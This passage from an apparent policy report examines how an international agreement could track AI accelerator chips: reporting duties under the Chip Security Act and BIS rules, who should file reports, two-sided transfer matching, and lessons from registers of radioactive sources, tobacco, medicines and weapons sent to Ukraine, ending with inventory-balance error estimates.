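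On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include the Act in the final defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Bloomberg, 4 December). Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

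The law might still not bring location checks. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department has up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Timed replies to a server would qualify, but so would periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. An earlier draft, which the House Rules Committee published in July 2025, also allowed certificates from American companies that keep control of their own chips. Eastland likewise describes the final measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. Commerce could therefore meet the Act's terms largely with inventories and certificates, which are forms of reporting. Under the bill, chipmakers would also have to notify the government when they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

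Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that the word "periodic" does not guarantee surprise, so owners might know when to put the chips back. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, but the quoted text supports the point. Location checks are less vulnerable to this problem because a server can send a challenge at any time without warning.

### One move, with and without a notification

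Suppose a cloud company moves a rack of 72 accelerators from Johor to Jakarta, about 900 km away, without announcing it. When the chips stop responding, the authority does not know whether the rack has failed, gone to a workshop or been sent to China. Ten days later the chips respond again, and their replies reach a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Replies from either city could arrive that quickly, so the server may record nothing unusual even though the declared address is now wrong.

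With a notification, the authority knows which 72 chips to expect, where and by what date. It can wait the ten days and then send its challenge from a server in Jakarta. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the rack within 200 km of the city. If no reply comes by that date, the authority knows whom to ask and where the rack last was. American satellite operators used Russia's notices from Votkinsk in a similar way.

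Location checks could replace some messages. Daily replies from an installed chip are more recent evidence than a declaration made every 90 days or six months, so owners of connected chips might only need to confirm their lists once a year. Moves within a city would need no message if the agreement set its rules by region. Sales would still need one, because a chip's reply does not change when its owner does. Shipment, storage, repair and scrapping would also need one, because the chip is switched off or gone and the authority can only know from a record how long to wait for a reply.

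## Who would file the reports

Even if every accelerator in service answered location checks, somebody would still have to report sales, storage, repairs and scrapping. The schemes differ in whom they rely on. A register of individual accelerators needs reports from the plant that packages each one and from every later owner. Batch reporting relies on sellers and buyers. A threshold needs reports only from the operators of large data centers. Location checks depend on the chip designer, which issues the keys and, in Nvidia's case, runs the servers that measure the delay. The question of who should file did not arise under New START, because each government reported its own missiles.

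### Five possible filers

| Filer | What it knows first-hand | Where its knowledge ends | What it could gain from a false report | How many there are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Models, quantities, first buyers, warranty claims | The first sale | Sales to barred customers | About five large ones |
| Chip factory or packaging plant | Wafers, working dies, finished packages | The factory gate | Little, unless its government wants chips off the books | A few dozen plants at most |
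| Server builder or distributor | Which accelerators went into which server, and who bought it | The next resale | Sales to barred customers | Fewer than ten large ones, and an unknown number of small resellers |
| Data-center operator | What is installed, running or under repair | A tenant's own machines, and the resale of old ones | Capacity above a limit, or barred customers | Roughly 200 to 100,000, depending on the threshold |
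| Customs authority | What the papers say about goods crossing the border | The port | Nothing commercially, but its government may want to hide imports | One per customs territory, fewer than 200 |

Factories and packaging plants have the least reason to lie. According to Avellar and Grunewald, factories that make advanced processors must already send BIS quarterly reports about some of the chip designers they work for. BIS also keeps lists of approved designers and packaging companies, according to the contents page of *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* in the eCFR, the online federal regulations. But a plant cannot report where an accelerator went after its customer collected it.

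Designers know the first buyer, and American law has a precedent for making the seller report. Under eCFR's *High performance computers*, exporters must file a report after shipping certain powerful computers to listed countries. Distributors and resellers know about the later sales, when accelerators are most often diverted, but they profit most directly from hiding a diversion. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, which builds servers.

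Data-center operators are the natural source for what is installed, but many only rent out space, power and cooling to tenants who own the servers, an arrangement called colocation. Uptime Institute, a data-center research organization, describes how operators responded when they had to report figures that only their tenants held. Equinix, a large operator, advised its tenants to report server performance per watt when the definition called for performance alone. Another operator considered sending its tenants a general letter and hoping that nobody would reply. An accelerator count would be simpler than a performance measure, but operators would still depend on their tenants for it.

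Customs officers have no commercial interest in chip sales. They could catch an exporter and an importer who reported different quantities, but they would learn nothing about sales within a country.

In a full register, the packaging plant would create the entry, the seller and buyer would both report each transfer, and the data-center owner or tenant would declare what is installed. Customs records would serve as a check on cross-border transfers.

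### Companies report to their government, and governments to each other

Two older treaties show how private companies can supply data for an agreement between states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each member state names a national authority. A chemical plant that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical declares this to its own government, which sends the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In the United States, companies file these declarations with BIS, and the State Department acts as the national authority.

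Nuclear accounting works the same way. A standard agreement with the IAEA requires the state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. Operators report to that system, and the state reports to the IAEA, which checks the state's findings. In the European Union, a regional body, Euratom, does much of this work for the member states.

The arrangement suits accelerators because a company would face only the law of the country where it operates. A Chinese cloud company, for example, would not have to report to the US government. Other parties could put all their questions to one office, which would have to get answers from the company, correct the record and punish false reports.

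An agreement would also have to settle how far a government is responsible for a company's false reports. If every false report counted as a breach by the state, one dishonest reseller could put its government in violation, but if none did, a cheating government could always blame a company. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a middle course. It requires members to prohibit violations by people and companies on their territory and to extend their criminal law to their citizens abroad. A similar clause for accelerators would require governments to investigate false reports by set deadlines, and failing to do so would be a breach by the state.

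A government planning to cheat would control both the companies and the office that collects their reports. New START had the same weakness, but inspectors and satellites made up for it.

### What American rules have asked for

Ordinary US export records do not include inventory logs, as Avellar and Grunewald note, so BIS could not compile a declaration of holdings from them. The exception was the program for validated end users, the approved foreign data centers. The late-2024 version of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required these data centers to report twice a year, by 15 July and 15 January, on the inventory of eligible items they had received, when the items arrived and who received them. They also had to describe how they were using the computing power and list their current customers. Companies that re-exported chips to them had to report for the same half-years, giving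 each recipient's name and address and the quantity and value of the goods. BIS could then compare what re-exporters reported sending with what data centers reported receiving.

In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a stricter version, which comes closer to a New START exchange than any other American rule on chips. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* would have required a company to submit a complete account of the chips at each facility every February and August, including those lost, damaged, moved or resold. Companies with approval for several countries would have given 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. They would also have had 30 days to report a theft or loss in transit. The accounts correspond to New START's declarations and the notices to its notifications.

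The government never enforced these guidelines. The rule of November 2026 then removed the data-center program, according to Holland & Knight, so approved data centers no longer have to report twice a year. The monthly report on exempt shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries remains. Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor files it, while Katten writes that the recipients must. An international agreement would have to name the filer for each kind of event, or the two companies involved might each assume that the other had reported.

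### Where responsibility stops

A designer or server builder is responsible for resold chips only if it knew of a plan to divert them, but it can be found to have known without admitting it. Avellar and Grunewald explain that warning signs, such as an order far larger than the buyer's business needs, oblige the exporter to ask questions. The exporter may not deliberately avoid learning about a diversion, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. BIS can by itself impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller, but an arrest takes an indictment by the Justice Department and usually extradition.

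The November rule extends responsibility past the sale in one respect. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data center that starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies after it has received its chips needs a license, and the duty falls on the owner, operator or whoever makes the transfer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the exporter must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance. BIS also expects the exporter to keep records of how the data center checks its customers. These duties concern who uses the chips, and BIS has no inventory that would show a reseller selling 200 of them to a customer who needs no license.

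BIS also has few people to follow up. Grunewald writes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that a single export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That region includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries the November rule singles out for their risk of diversion. BIS makes about 1,500 end-user checks a year across all controlled goods. Salehi reported in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026) that a Commerce Department audit found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not close the gap. BIS did not write the November rule itself, and its announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026).

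### Private auditors

Grunewald and his co-author propose to fill part of the gap with private auditors. BIS would accredit them and approve their audit plans, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one. The auditors might be large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, manufacturers, or companies set up for the purpose. They would visit data centers at random, compare the number of servers with the expected number, and examine a few closely. BIS could penalize an auditor that did not carry out its plan.

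He estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of their price. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the program. At the same rate, a stock of 20 million accelerators would require 16,800 inspections a year, eleven times as many as BIS now makes for all goods, and would cost about $50 million a year.

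That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that may involve foreign travel, although he calls the estimate an upper bound. Even at ten times the price, audits would add only 0.05 percent to the cost of the chips. The 95 percent figure is a bigger concern, because a randomly chosen chip probably sits in a large data center. A trading company with 50 servers would receive far fewer visits than Microsoft, though it is more likely to be diverting chips.

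The importer would also pay the company that inspects it. An auditor that finds more problems could lose customers to one that finds fewer, and BIS would have to notice the difference. The national authority could reduce this problem by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself. In an agreement between rivals, auditors accredited by one government would have no standing with the other. They could improve national reports but could not replace international inspectors.

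### Following one mismatch to its end

Under two-sided reporting, the seller and the buyer each report the same transfer, and somebody compares the two reports. The validated end users' program had part of this system, since exporters also had to send the recipient a written list of what they were shipping.

Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells 64 eight-chip servers to a cloud company in Indonesia. The distributor reports 512 accelerators to the Singaporean authority, and the buyer reports 512 to the Indonesian one. Both authorities send their lists to the agreement's technical body. The totals match, but only 504 identifiers appear on both lists. Eight appear only on the seller's list, and eight others only on the buyer's.

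The technical body sends a query to both governments, and Singapore's authority asks the distributor for an explanation within, say, a week. The distributor's staff find that one server failed a test on the day of shipping, so the warehouse packed a spare, and nobody changed the list. If they are right, the spare's eight accelerators are in Indonesia and the failed server is still in Singapore.

The distributor files a correction that takes the spare off its account and puts the failed server back. The original report stays on record, as in nuclear accounting. An official then inspects the failed server at the warehouse. Probably only one of its accelerators is broken, so the other seven can sign a challenge with their keys, and the official can compare the number on the eighth package with the register. If all eight are there, Singapore reports the result and the technical body closes the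 case.

If the server is missing, the spare may have been used to hide a diversion. Singapore would then know that eight accelerators are unaccounted for and which company last held them, and it would have a false report as evidence. It would open an investigation and tell the other parties what it found. If it refused, the refusal could count against it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement could define a lack of cooperation as a procedural violation, or presume that it indicates a real breach.

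The check works because the buyer wants credit only for what it received, while the seller wants the goods off its account. Companies that collude don't have these opposing interests, so their reports would match even if they were false.

### What the reports would give away

Accelerator orders are among the most sensitive figures in the industry. A cloud company's orders show competitors how much capacity it will have months from now and which chip designer it favors. A distributor's reports list its customers, whom another distributor could then approach. Comparing a packaging plant's output with the dies delivered to it shows how many it ruins, and repair reports show which models fail most often. Validated end users had to submit customer lists, which also disclosed who was renting the machines.

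Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate it in a few hands. One of their safeguards is to limit verification to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. A register that starts at 16 H100s would remove that protection from many small owners.

Much of the sensitive detail need not leave the country. The national authority needs the names of sellers and buyers, but other governments could receive the total for each chip model and the list of declared sites, with code numbers in place of company names. They would learn a company's name only when an inspection or a mismatch required it. Companies could also report deliveries instead of orders, which would keep their plans private until the chips arrived. A longer delay would make the reports less useful, because servers on a 90-day-old list may have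 changed hands.

Two-sided reports could hide the identifiers too. The seller would send the buyer a random number with the invoice, and each would hash it together with each chip's identifier and submit only the hashes. Matching hashes would show the technical body that both had reported the same chip, without revealing which one. Without the random number, anyone could hash all the likely serial numbers and look for matches, because serial numbers follow a pattern. Since the random number would change with every sale, nobody could follow a chip through several owners from the hashes alone, so the national authorities would keep the real identifiers.

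Companies will also want to know what happens if an official leaks their data. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) describes the problem in Malaysia, where the government is preparing a law on chip disclosure. The trade ministry had no details about operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst, said operators had never had to provide those details and most were bound by confidentiality agreements. He thought a secure and confidential way to report should come first.

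### Who reports for Taiwan

Taiwan could not sign an agreement as a state if China were a party. Nuclear inspectors already work there under a separate arrangement, but a filing system would also need someone to act as the national authority.

Taiwan's own government could file the reports under a technical agreement that leaves its status open. China and Taiwan both already belong to the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". Alternatively, TSMC could report to the United States, where its largest customers are based. Beijing would then receive its figures on Taiwanese production from its main rival and would have good reason to distrust them. The designers could also report the data they collect from the plants, but this would remove the independent check on the designers.

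Filing by Taiwan's own government looks like the best choice, and leaving the matter open would be worse than any of the three. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bar members from selling accelerators to non-members. If Taiwan counted as a non-member, TSMC's home market would be cut off, and the technical body would have no right to enter TSMC's plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention has this defect, since Taiwan is not a member and the convention has barred members since 2000 from trading one class of listed chemicals with non-members. American chip rules avoid it by naming Taiwan separately. Holland & Knight note that under the November rule, designers based in Taiwan can still qualify as "authorized", while those in many other countries, including Israel, cannot.

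### Companies that fall between governments

A company may also operate where no government has the power to make it report. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data center in Johor. The building belonged to the Malaysian group YTL, and Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed International. Four companies in three countries were therefore connected to the same chips.

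Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, initially saw no law that would let his government investigate Speedmatrix, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia already controlled exports of advanced American chips from its territory, but those controls did not cover the use of chips inside the country. By late November, government agencies were checking the case, and the minister referred questions about a police investigation to a colleague.

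An agreement could close this gap by making each state responsible for the accelerators on its territory, whoever owns the company. Malaysia would then have to declare the chips in Johor and decide whether YTL or Speedmatrix filed the reports. The sending state would be responsible for chips in transit between countries until the receiving state confirmed their arrival.

The rule would not help when chips go to a country outside the agreement. Members could ban such sales or put pressure on the country. In BIS's November rule, the measures that the Commerce Department will consider against countries that tolerate evasion include import restrictions and new license requirements. Pressure may lead to a declaration law, but whoever applies it will influence what the law covers. The Straits Times reports that Malaysian data centers will have to declare only accelerators subject to US export controls.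 Accelerators made without American technology would not have to be declared, and the law's coverage would change whenever Washington changed its controls.

### A trial that could settle the choice

Malaysia would be a good place to find out which filers are reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports 55 data-center projects operating there and 117 approved, few enough to examine one by one. The minister has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Under the planned law, operators would declare how many GPUs they import, how much power they use, and who runs the facility.

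Power readings cannot replace a list of the chips. GPUs that draw 7 megawatts at full load could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 of the newer B200s, and few facilities run at exactly full load. The minister has not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or accept inspections.

Officials could take one quarter's deliveries and collect lists of chip identifiers from the packaging plants, the sellers, the data-center operators and customs. Wherever two lists differed, they would visit the sites and record which was right. If the operators' lists turned out to be nearly complete, an agreement could rely on their reports and spare sellers most of the paperwork. If most errors involved rented space or small resellers, requiring both buyer and seller to report each sale would be worth the extra paperwork.

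A trial in Malaysia could not show whether Beijing would report honestly on its own companies, but the H200s now going to China offer a modest test. American officials can total the shipments that leave, and Chinese customs can total those that arrive. The two governments could exchange these totals every quarter without sending inspectors. The first unexplained difference would show whether either government answers the other's questions.

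## What registers of other goods in private hands have achieved

Governments keep registers of dangerous, valuable or heavily taxed goods, and in a few cases auditors have counted the missing and late entries. Three of these registers cover goods that private companies hold: radioactive sources and prescription medicines in the United States, and tobacco in the European Union. A fourth covers American weapons given to Ukraine, and comes closest to a register of items in another state's hands.

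| Goods | Items and filers | Unit of report | Deadline | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive sources, US | Tens of thousands of sources; about 1,300 licensees in 2010 | One source | Next business day | 19% of transfers had no receipt after six months |
| Prescription medicines, US | Billions of packages a year; makers, wholesalers and tens of thousands of pharmacies | One package | At the time of sale | No central register to audit |
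| Tobacco, EU | Roughly 20 billion cigarette packs a year; makers, importers and wholesalers | One pack, linked to its carton and pallet | 24 hours, falling to 3 in 2028 | No comparable rate |
| Monitored weapons, Ukraine | Number redacted, value $2.6 billion in May 2024; a US embassy office and the Ukrainian forces | One weapon | First inventory within 90 days, then yearly | 60% overdue in June 2023, 12% in May 2024 |

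### One receipt in five missing

Hospitals, factories and laboratories use sealed capsules of radioactive material, called sources, the strongest of which can kill. In 2005 Congress ordered a tracking system for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then wrote a rule requiring manufacturers to give each strong source a unique serial number. License holders must report every strong source they make, send, receive, take apart or dispose of. Reports are due by the close of the next business day, according to eCFR, and one report can cover several sources. Each January, license holders compare the database with what they have and correct the differences.

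The National Source Tracking System has nearly everything that supporters of a full chip register ask for, and it covers far fewer items and filers. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) found large gaps in the system's first year and a half. In a December 2009 report, 106 of 560 transfers (19 percent) had been open for at least six months, meaning that the sender had reported a shipment but the database had no record that anyone received it. In April 2010, 242 of 1,276 shipments (also 19 percent) had been open for at least 30 days.

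If the receivers had merely been slow, far fewer shipments should have been open after six months than after one. The comparison is weak because the two reports cover different shipments, and the older ones date from the system's first months. Still, it suggests that many shipments stayed open until somebody followed up.

NRC staff knew of no lost or missing sources at the time. Some transfers were open because their reports were waiting in a backlog. Others were shipments that had never happened, or involved sources too weak to need a report. The software also created some open transfers. A receiver who reported before the sender had to enter a placeholder for the shipment, and when the sender's report arrived, the database showed a second shipment that nobody had received.

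The inspector general traced most of the trouble to manual entry. The NRC had designed the system for licensees to enter their own data online, but in December 2009 a contractor typed in about 70 percent of the transactions, mostly from faxes. Some faxes arrived blank or illegible, and licensees got no confirmation that a form had come through. Getting online access required a notarized identity declaration, a smart card and a card reader, and nearly half of the licensees surveyed had waited two to six months for access. By May 2010 only 41 percent of licensees had anyone with access. Receivers, who have less to gain by reporting quickly, used the online system less than senders did. In one week of April 2010, licensees entered 48 percent of shipments online but only 28 percent of receipts.

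For an accelerator register, the main danger of such a record is that it hides real losses. If someone had stolen one of those 560 shipments, its entry would have looked like the 105 others that clerks had failed to close.

The audit is now sixteen years old, and licensees may have become better at filing. They can still report by fax, post or telephone, according to a page that the NRC last reviewed in August 2025. Reporting takes licensees little time. The NRC estimates that 977 respondents file 17,825 reports a year and spend 2,181 hours on them in total, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Asks*, a summary of an official notice. That is about seven minutes per report, or roughly one full-time job nationwide.

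The system also covers only the two most dangerous of the five categories that the IAEA uses to rank sources. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the NRC add the third. For now, a buyer could collect several weaker sources that together exceed the tracking threshold without any transfer appearing in the database. Small lots of accelerators could escape a cluster threshold in the same way.

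### Billions of packs and packages

The EU's tobacco system handles far more items than any chip register would. It covers twenty billion packs of cigarettes a year, a thousand times the world's present stock of accelerators. Since May 2019, EU law has required a unique code on every pack. Each member state appoints an issuer, independent of the tobacco industry, to generate the codes, which expire if the manufacturer does not use them within six months. Machines on the production line scan each pack, and a device from an independent supplier records the check.

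The packs then travel in cartons, cases and pallets, each with its own code linked to the codes inside. When a wholesaler scans a pallet, the system records the movement of thousands of packs. If the wholesaler breaks up the pallet, it scans the cartons instead. Companies must report most movements within 24 hours, and within three hours from May 2028. They report a dispatch before the goods leave, much as Russia did with missiles from Votkinsk. Manufacturers must pay for the scanning equipment that wholesalers and other distributors use.

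The system lets companies report packs in batches while keeping a list of the individual packs in each batch, and it shows that such links can work at very large scale. It is harder to establish how much smuggling the system has prevented. Counterfeit packs and packs smuggled in from outside the EU never enter it, so an inspector can see that their codes are missing or false but cannot trace them. For genuine packs, the register shows the last company that reported them.

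The United States tracks prescription medicines without a central register. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each package carries a barcode with its serial number, lot number and expiry date. Sellers pass this data to buyers electronically, and each company keeps its own records for six years and must produce them when regulators investigate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore cannot compute a mismatch rate as the NRC's auditors did. Sellers have a strong reason to report on time, because the law bars buyers from accepting a package without the data.

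That rule helps to explain the delays. If a computer fault separated a shipment from its data, a pharmacy could run out of a medicine that was sitting in a warehouse. Congress set a November 2023 deadline for electronic tracing of each package. The FDA first allowed another year, then gave more time to companies that had begun connecting their systems. Manufacturers got until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025. Pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians got until November 2026. The FDA thought that groups with more and smaller filers needed longer. Small resellers of accelerators would probably also be the last to comply. They matter more to an agreement than small pharmacies do to drug safety, because diversion so often happens among these resellers.

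All three registers took years to start. Companies began reporting radioactive sources more than three years after Congress asked for the system. Tobacco tracking took five years from directive to first scan, and medicine tracking took more than a decade. Scher and Thiergart's estimate that a chip register could be running in less than a year looks optimistic by comparison. Governments could move faster under a security agreement than under ordinary commercial regulation. The few companies that make and buy most accelerators could probably file within months, but the rest of the market would need longer.

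Cigarettes and medicines also leave their registers quickly. The tobacco system follows a pack only as far as the shop, and medicine records stop at the pharmacy, so neither has to establish what smokers or patients hold. Old stock also ran out by itself; the EU let shops sell unmarked cigarettes for one more year, after which few remained. Accelerators are more like radioactive sources and weapons, because the longest phase of their life begins when the last buyer installs them, and those bought before a register began would stay in use for years.

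### Weapons in another country's hands

The United States keeps track of certain weapons after it gives or sells them to other governments. The strictest form, enhanced end-use monitoring, covers items with sensitive technology or a high risk of misuse, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. American officials must find each item by serial number within 90 days of its arrival and again every year, and record the results in a central database.

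In February 2022 Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and most American staff left the country as thousands of monitored weapons began to arrive. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by June 2023 Ukraine had received $1.699 billion worth of these weapons, and that inventories were overdue for 59 percent of them by value. In February 2023 inventories had been overdue for 87 percent of the items.

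The war explains much of this. Nobody could safely check serial numbers at the front, and weapons often went there within days of arriving. The Defense Department had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022. In March 2023 the responsible embassy office had one American employee and three local staff in the neighboring country that the weapons passed through.

Other failures were clerical and could have happened anywhere. In a sample of 174 weapons that officials added to the database after October 2022, 144 had a recorded transfer date, and all 144 were added 4 to 27 days after the transfer. Some Stinger gripstocks (the reusable part that fires the missile) were added 7 to 15 months late. The Army had emailed a list of serial numbers, but the database's help desk did not enter all of them. The Air Force office in charge of one type of missile did not know it had to send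 serial numbers.

A year later the record was much better. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), the overdue share had fallen to 12 percent of items by May 2024, or about 8 percent by value, although the total value had grown to $2.61 billion. American military departments had become better at sending serial numbers before shipment, and crews at the transit hubs in Poland had new procedures. Ukrainian forces were also sending a quarterly inventory by serial number, which the embassy office compared with its own database.

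Part of the improvement therefore depends on Ukraine's own reports. When its forces reported a missile as fired, lost or destroyed, the embassy office marked it inactive and it no longer counted as overdue. There was usually nothing left to inspect. The DoD Office of Inspector General judged that many of the weapons sent in 2022 and never inventoried had probably been used up. But in one review, embassy staff found 421 items that Ukraine had first reported as lost, destroyed or expended and later listed as on hand. These were probably wartime mistakes, but a government could deliberately file the same kind of report to hide working accelerators.

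Weapons that reached Ukraine through a third country had the poorest records. The State Department must approve such transfers, but it did not always tell the officials who ran the database, so a missile already in Ukraine could still be listed under the donor country. In the follow-up, 30 percent of these items had no inventory data. American staff had inventoried none of the 32 in the earlier sample before they entered Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had inventoried nine, and seven of those were added to the database only after the Ukrainians reported them. The inspector general recommended that a single office notify both the sending and the receiving side of each approved transfer. An agreement on accelerators would need the same rule, because one sale may pass through three national authorities.

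In the latest quarterly report from the inspectors general who jointly oversee American aid to Ukraine (Lead IG, 2026), US European Command says the Defense Department has found no credible evidence of illicit diversion. This is only partly reassuring, because capture on the battlefield does not count as diversion and the January 2024 evaluation did not investigate whether diversion had occurred. Monitors from the State Department's law-enforcement bureau, who track a separate set of equipment, still cannot travel close to the front and rely on partners for checks there.

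### What the better records have in common

Having few filers helps, but the source-tracking system had only 1,300 licensees, and they still left a fifth of transfers open. They lacked an easy way to file. An accelerator register could start from a better position, because packaging plants and large cloud companies already keep their inventories in software. Smaller owners and resellers would resemble the small pharmacies, and a register would need to give them a simple scanner or a web form that confirms receipt at once. Under the EU's approach, chip designers would pay for the equipment.

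Scanning is the clearest difference between the tobacco system and the early source-tracking system. Ukraine's record also improved after its forces and the embassy office began using barcode scanners widely in November 2022, but other changes came at the same time and Ukraine had only about ten scanners. Attestation is better than a barcode for accelerators that are running, but staff would still have to scan a label on the rack or crate during storage or transit.

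A penalty works best when it takes effect without an official having to act. Under the medicine law, a missing record stops the sale. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended better document control and easier access, but none of its four recommendations concerned fines for late reports. In Ukraine, the embassy office did not enforce the deadlines for reporting losses, and stopping deliveries would have punished an ally under attack. For accelerators, a seller could hold back the next shipment until the buyer had confirmed the last one. A late server costs money but does not leave a patient without medicine, so regulators could apply the rule more strictly than the FDA has. The rule would not work against a country that makes its own chips, and governments might hesitate to use it against their largest companies.

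Physical inventories matter most for goods that stay in use. Ukraine's repeated counts found the 421 items wrongly listed as gone, which comparing shipping records could not have done. Accelerators are easier to count than missiles at the front, since they stand in buildings with power and network connections, and software can count the running ones every day. A person still has to check spare, broken and stored chips. Owners can do most of this counting, as the holders of radioactive sources do each January, but somebody else has to recount a sample.

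### When the filer is the government

These registers were built mainly to catch theft, smuggling and careless paperwork by people whom a government can punish. A licensee that invents a receipt risks losing its license, and a wholesaler that does so risks prosecution. If a government ordered false entries about accelerators, it would also control the scanners, fines and yearly counts.

Monitoring in Ukraine comes closest to this situation, since the United States depends on another state's reports. But Ukraine wanted more weapons, so it had reason to keep American officials satisfied, and it agreed to serial-number inventories during a war. A government hiding accelerators would have the opposite interest. The fall from 60 to 12 percent shows how quickly a cooperative state can repair its records, but not how an uncooperative one would behave. Nuclear accounting and the CFE Treaty are better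 guides to that, because under both, inspectors checked what governments had declared.

The error rates also measure only the mistakes that the records reveal. A government that falsified its entries would try to make the shipment, receipt and inventory agree, so its register could have fewer mismatches than an honest one. An agreement should therefore not treat a low mismatch rate as proof of honesty. Frequent honest mistakes would also help a government cheat. If every party normally left a fifth of its transfers open, a government could divert a shipment, leave the receipt blank and blame a clerk, and the other parties would have no more reason to suspect it than anyone else.

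## How large the error in a national count would be

How much a government could hide behind ordinary mistakes depends on how large those mistakes are. Nuclear operators find out by drawing up a balance each time they physically count their material. The same sum works for the accelerators in one country over one year:

Opening stock + production + imports − exports − destroyed chips − counted stock = inventory difference

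The first five terms give the number of accelerators an inspector should expect from the records, and the sixth gives the number found. A positive result means chips are missing, and a negative result means unrecorded chips have been found.

| Term | Meaning for accelerators | How well anyone knows it today |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Every accelerator in the country on the register's first day, running or not | Poorly, since no government has counted |
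| Production | Packages that passed their final test at plants in the country | Nvidia's sales to within roughly 15 percent, Huawei's output to within a factor of about two |
| Imports | Accelerators that entered the country, loose or inside servers | Lawful quantities from customs papers, smuggled ones only by inference |
| Exports | Accelerators that left, including those sent abroad for repair | The first foreign buyer, and little after that |
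| Destroyed chips | Accelerators that owners broke up or scrapped for good | Hardly at all |
| Counted stock | What owners list and inspectors confirm on one day | Well in large data centers, poorly elsewhere |

Opening stock is the least reliable term because it depends on records from before the register. Epoch AI's sales table begins in 2022 for Nvidia and Google, but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The last three supplied nearly a third of the chips listed for the first quarter of 2024. Their earlier chips add little computing capacity, but whoever compiles the register would still have to find them.

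Chips in transit or storage also add error to the count. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, took about three months to install new accelerators in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. If factories deliver ten million accelerators a year, delays of that length would leave between 1 million and 2.5 million uninstalled at any time. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, but outsiders cannot convert that figure into a number of chips. If chips stayed on the seller's account until the buyer confirmed receipt, the count would still include those in transit.

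### Why some errors cancel and others do not

Suppose a country draws up its first balance with the invented figures below. The last column shows the typical random error in each term, meaning that the true number lies within that distance of the listed figure about two times in three.

| Term | Accelerators | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Production | 500,000 | 5,000 |
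| Imports | 1,500,000 | 15,000 |
| Exports | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Destroyed chips | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Counted stock | 5,660,000 | 10,000 |
| Inventory difference | 40,000 | 85,000 |

The six errors add up to 132,000, but they would rarely all point the same way. If they are independent, the typical error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 85,000. Chance could easily account for the 40,000 missing chips, so they would not be grounds for accusing the government.

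The balance would be more accurate in the second year, because the first year's count becomes the new opening stock. Its error of 10,000 replaces the error of 80,000, and if the other errors stay the same, the typical error of the balance falls to about 29,000. A steady diversion would also build up over time, while the random errors would partly cancel. If inspectors added up the yearly differences and raised an alarm at twice the typical error, they would notice a diversion of 50,000 chips a year after two years and one of 15,000 a year after twelve.

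Systematic errors do not shrink in this way. If 1,000 data centers with 20,000 accelerators each miscount by about 200, some too high and some too low, the typical error of the total is about 6,300, or 0.03 percent of 20 million. But if every site uses software that misses spare chips on the shelf, and spares make up 1 percent of the stock, the total is 200,000 too low. Adding more sites or repeating the count with the same software would not help.

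A wrong opening stock can be even worse. If the government in the example left 300,000 accelerators off its first declaration and hid them from every later count, both sides of the balance would omit them, and the inventory difference would show nothing unusual in any year.

### Errors in the estimates of Nvidia's sales

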